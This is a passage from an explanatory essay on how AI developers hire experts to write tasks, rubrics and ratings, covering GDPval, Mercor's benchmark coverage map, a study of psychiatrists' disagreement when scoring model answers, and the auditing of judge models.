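Most jobs involve more than answering a well-written request. Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers, teachers and other professionals create what it calls worlds. In Dzieza's example, a fictional mining company is considering entering the data-centre business. The team gets email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and produces a hundred or more documents, including meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team uses this material to write tasks that a model fails, with rubrics and ideal answers.

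Realistic tasks can need a lot of checking, as GDPval shows. Its contributors averaged 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements, then someone from the relevant occupation checked that it was realistic and possible to complete. OpenAI's models also screened submissions for missing files or tasks that were too easy, but the experts could overrule them.

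Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, private information or communication between people. They also gave the models the full context, which workers often have to piece together. When the researchers removed some of that context, the models did worse. Experts who know what a request usually leaves out can build harder tests.

A lot of work has no public tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test prompts. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Lawyers' tasks have many prompts, for instance, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none.

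Mercor sells this kind of data, and its list of benchmarks is incomplete, so the true coverage is higher. Models may do a task well even if no benchmark covers it, but a developer would have to pay someone who knows the job to find out.

### Languages, cultures and taste in writing

Companies also hire people for knowledge that no degree certifies. Dzieza found one advertisement for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain slang and social norms in clear, logical language.

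The linguist's experience suggests that knowing facts about a rare language is no longer enough, because a model can look them up. It is harder to look up how an answer will sound to people who speak the language. NVIDIA required fluency from the raters who compared non-English answers for HelpSteer3-Preference. This suggests that one developer thought it needed fluent raters, but it doesn't show how many errors they would catch that a current judge model would miss.

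AI companies also pay for taste in writing. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work they want as editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler.

Judge models' preferences have differed consistently from those of professionals on at least one point, how much detail an answer should have. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The dietitians and psychologists often preferred short answers in plain language, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with the psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%, although those percentages come from only a few comparisons.

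Some failures of taste are easy to fix by telling a model to check its work, without teaching it what good work looks like. GPT-5 lost many GDPval comparisons because of bad formatting, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. OpenAI wrote a general prompt that told the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points.

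There is no checklist for judging which of two poems is better. Two good poets may disagree, so the developer has to decide whose taste to pay for.

### Clinical judgment, and what a credential proves

Psychiatrists disagree too, even about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then worked alone. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and whether the answer was clear about an AI's limits.

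The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the overall value was 0.269. The scores differed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where each score was about 0.6 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

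Interviews explained part of the disagreement. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third put cultural context first and was the strictest about an AI's limits, giving high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI. Almost no answer did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2.

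Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared answers instead of scoring them. If one psychiatrist is always half a point stricter than another, they can still prefer the same answer, but this version of the intraclass correlation counts the half point as disagreement. Comparisons wouldn't resolve all of it, because a psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 for the same reason can't use that reason to choose between them.

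Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where r is the reliability of one. With r = 0.269, three psychiatrists reach 0.525, and it would take nine to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent. For the question about an AI's limits, it would take 32. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average can be a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's approach to care. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the scores of different approaches separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for a model to be cautious or for a person to review the case.

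The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US. None scored the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from each person's own inconsistency. But the study weakens the assumption behind the $25 expert who is wrong 8% of the time. An error rate requires a right answer, and one of the psychiatrists said there is no objective test for a good response.

A credential is still good evidence that someone knows a field's facts, but much weaker evidence of how they will weigh one risk against another. A dietitian should spot a false claim about carbohydrates, and other dietitians will probably agree. Developers can separate questions of fact from questions of judgment. For example, psychiatrists should be able to agree on whether an answer mentions that it comes from an AI. Whether the answer must mention this is a product decision, and a developer that averages three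 psychiatrists' scores has made that decision without realizing it.

### Auditing judges

Expert labels can also reveal where a judge model goes wrong. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's more capable models than when grading other companies' models. Since the grader was based on GPT-5, this is consistent with a preference for familiar writing. OpenAI could see the pattern only because experts had graded the same work. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python, or struggled with sounds other than speech.

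An audit of this quality is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

A model can do part of the auditing, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier did for mathematical proofs. But for work without definite errors, a model that checks another model's judgments may have the same biases, so the developer still needs a gold set labeled by people.

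### Does demand end once a model has learned the skill?

Demand for experts in a particular topic often runs out. People in the industry described the usual pattern to Dzieza. A developer discovers, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a data company to find chemists. They produce a batch of tasks, then wait while the developer tests whether the data helped. The next request may be for organic chemists only, or for biologists. One linguist had been out of work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him, and the new projects he saw were for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

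Demand for experts as a whole has held up so far. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) described surging demand for specialised professionals, at $150 an hour or more. If Mercor's map is even roughly right, developers can keep moving to new occupations for a long time. This doesn't help a chemist whose topic is finished, unless the chemist has another skill to sell. One of the chemists Dzieza met had also found work demonstrating poker and singing.

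Skill at writing criteria and auditing judges should stay valuable longer than knowledge of any one topic, because each new model makes new mistakes and needs a new measurement. But experts may become less useful as graders as models improve. In GDPval, experts agreed with one another most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. If better models reduced agreement among experts from 71% to 60%, the same conversion as before would put each expert's accuracy at about 72%. A judge model that was right 75% of the time would then be more accurate as well as cheaper.
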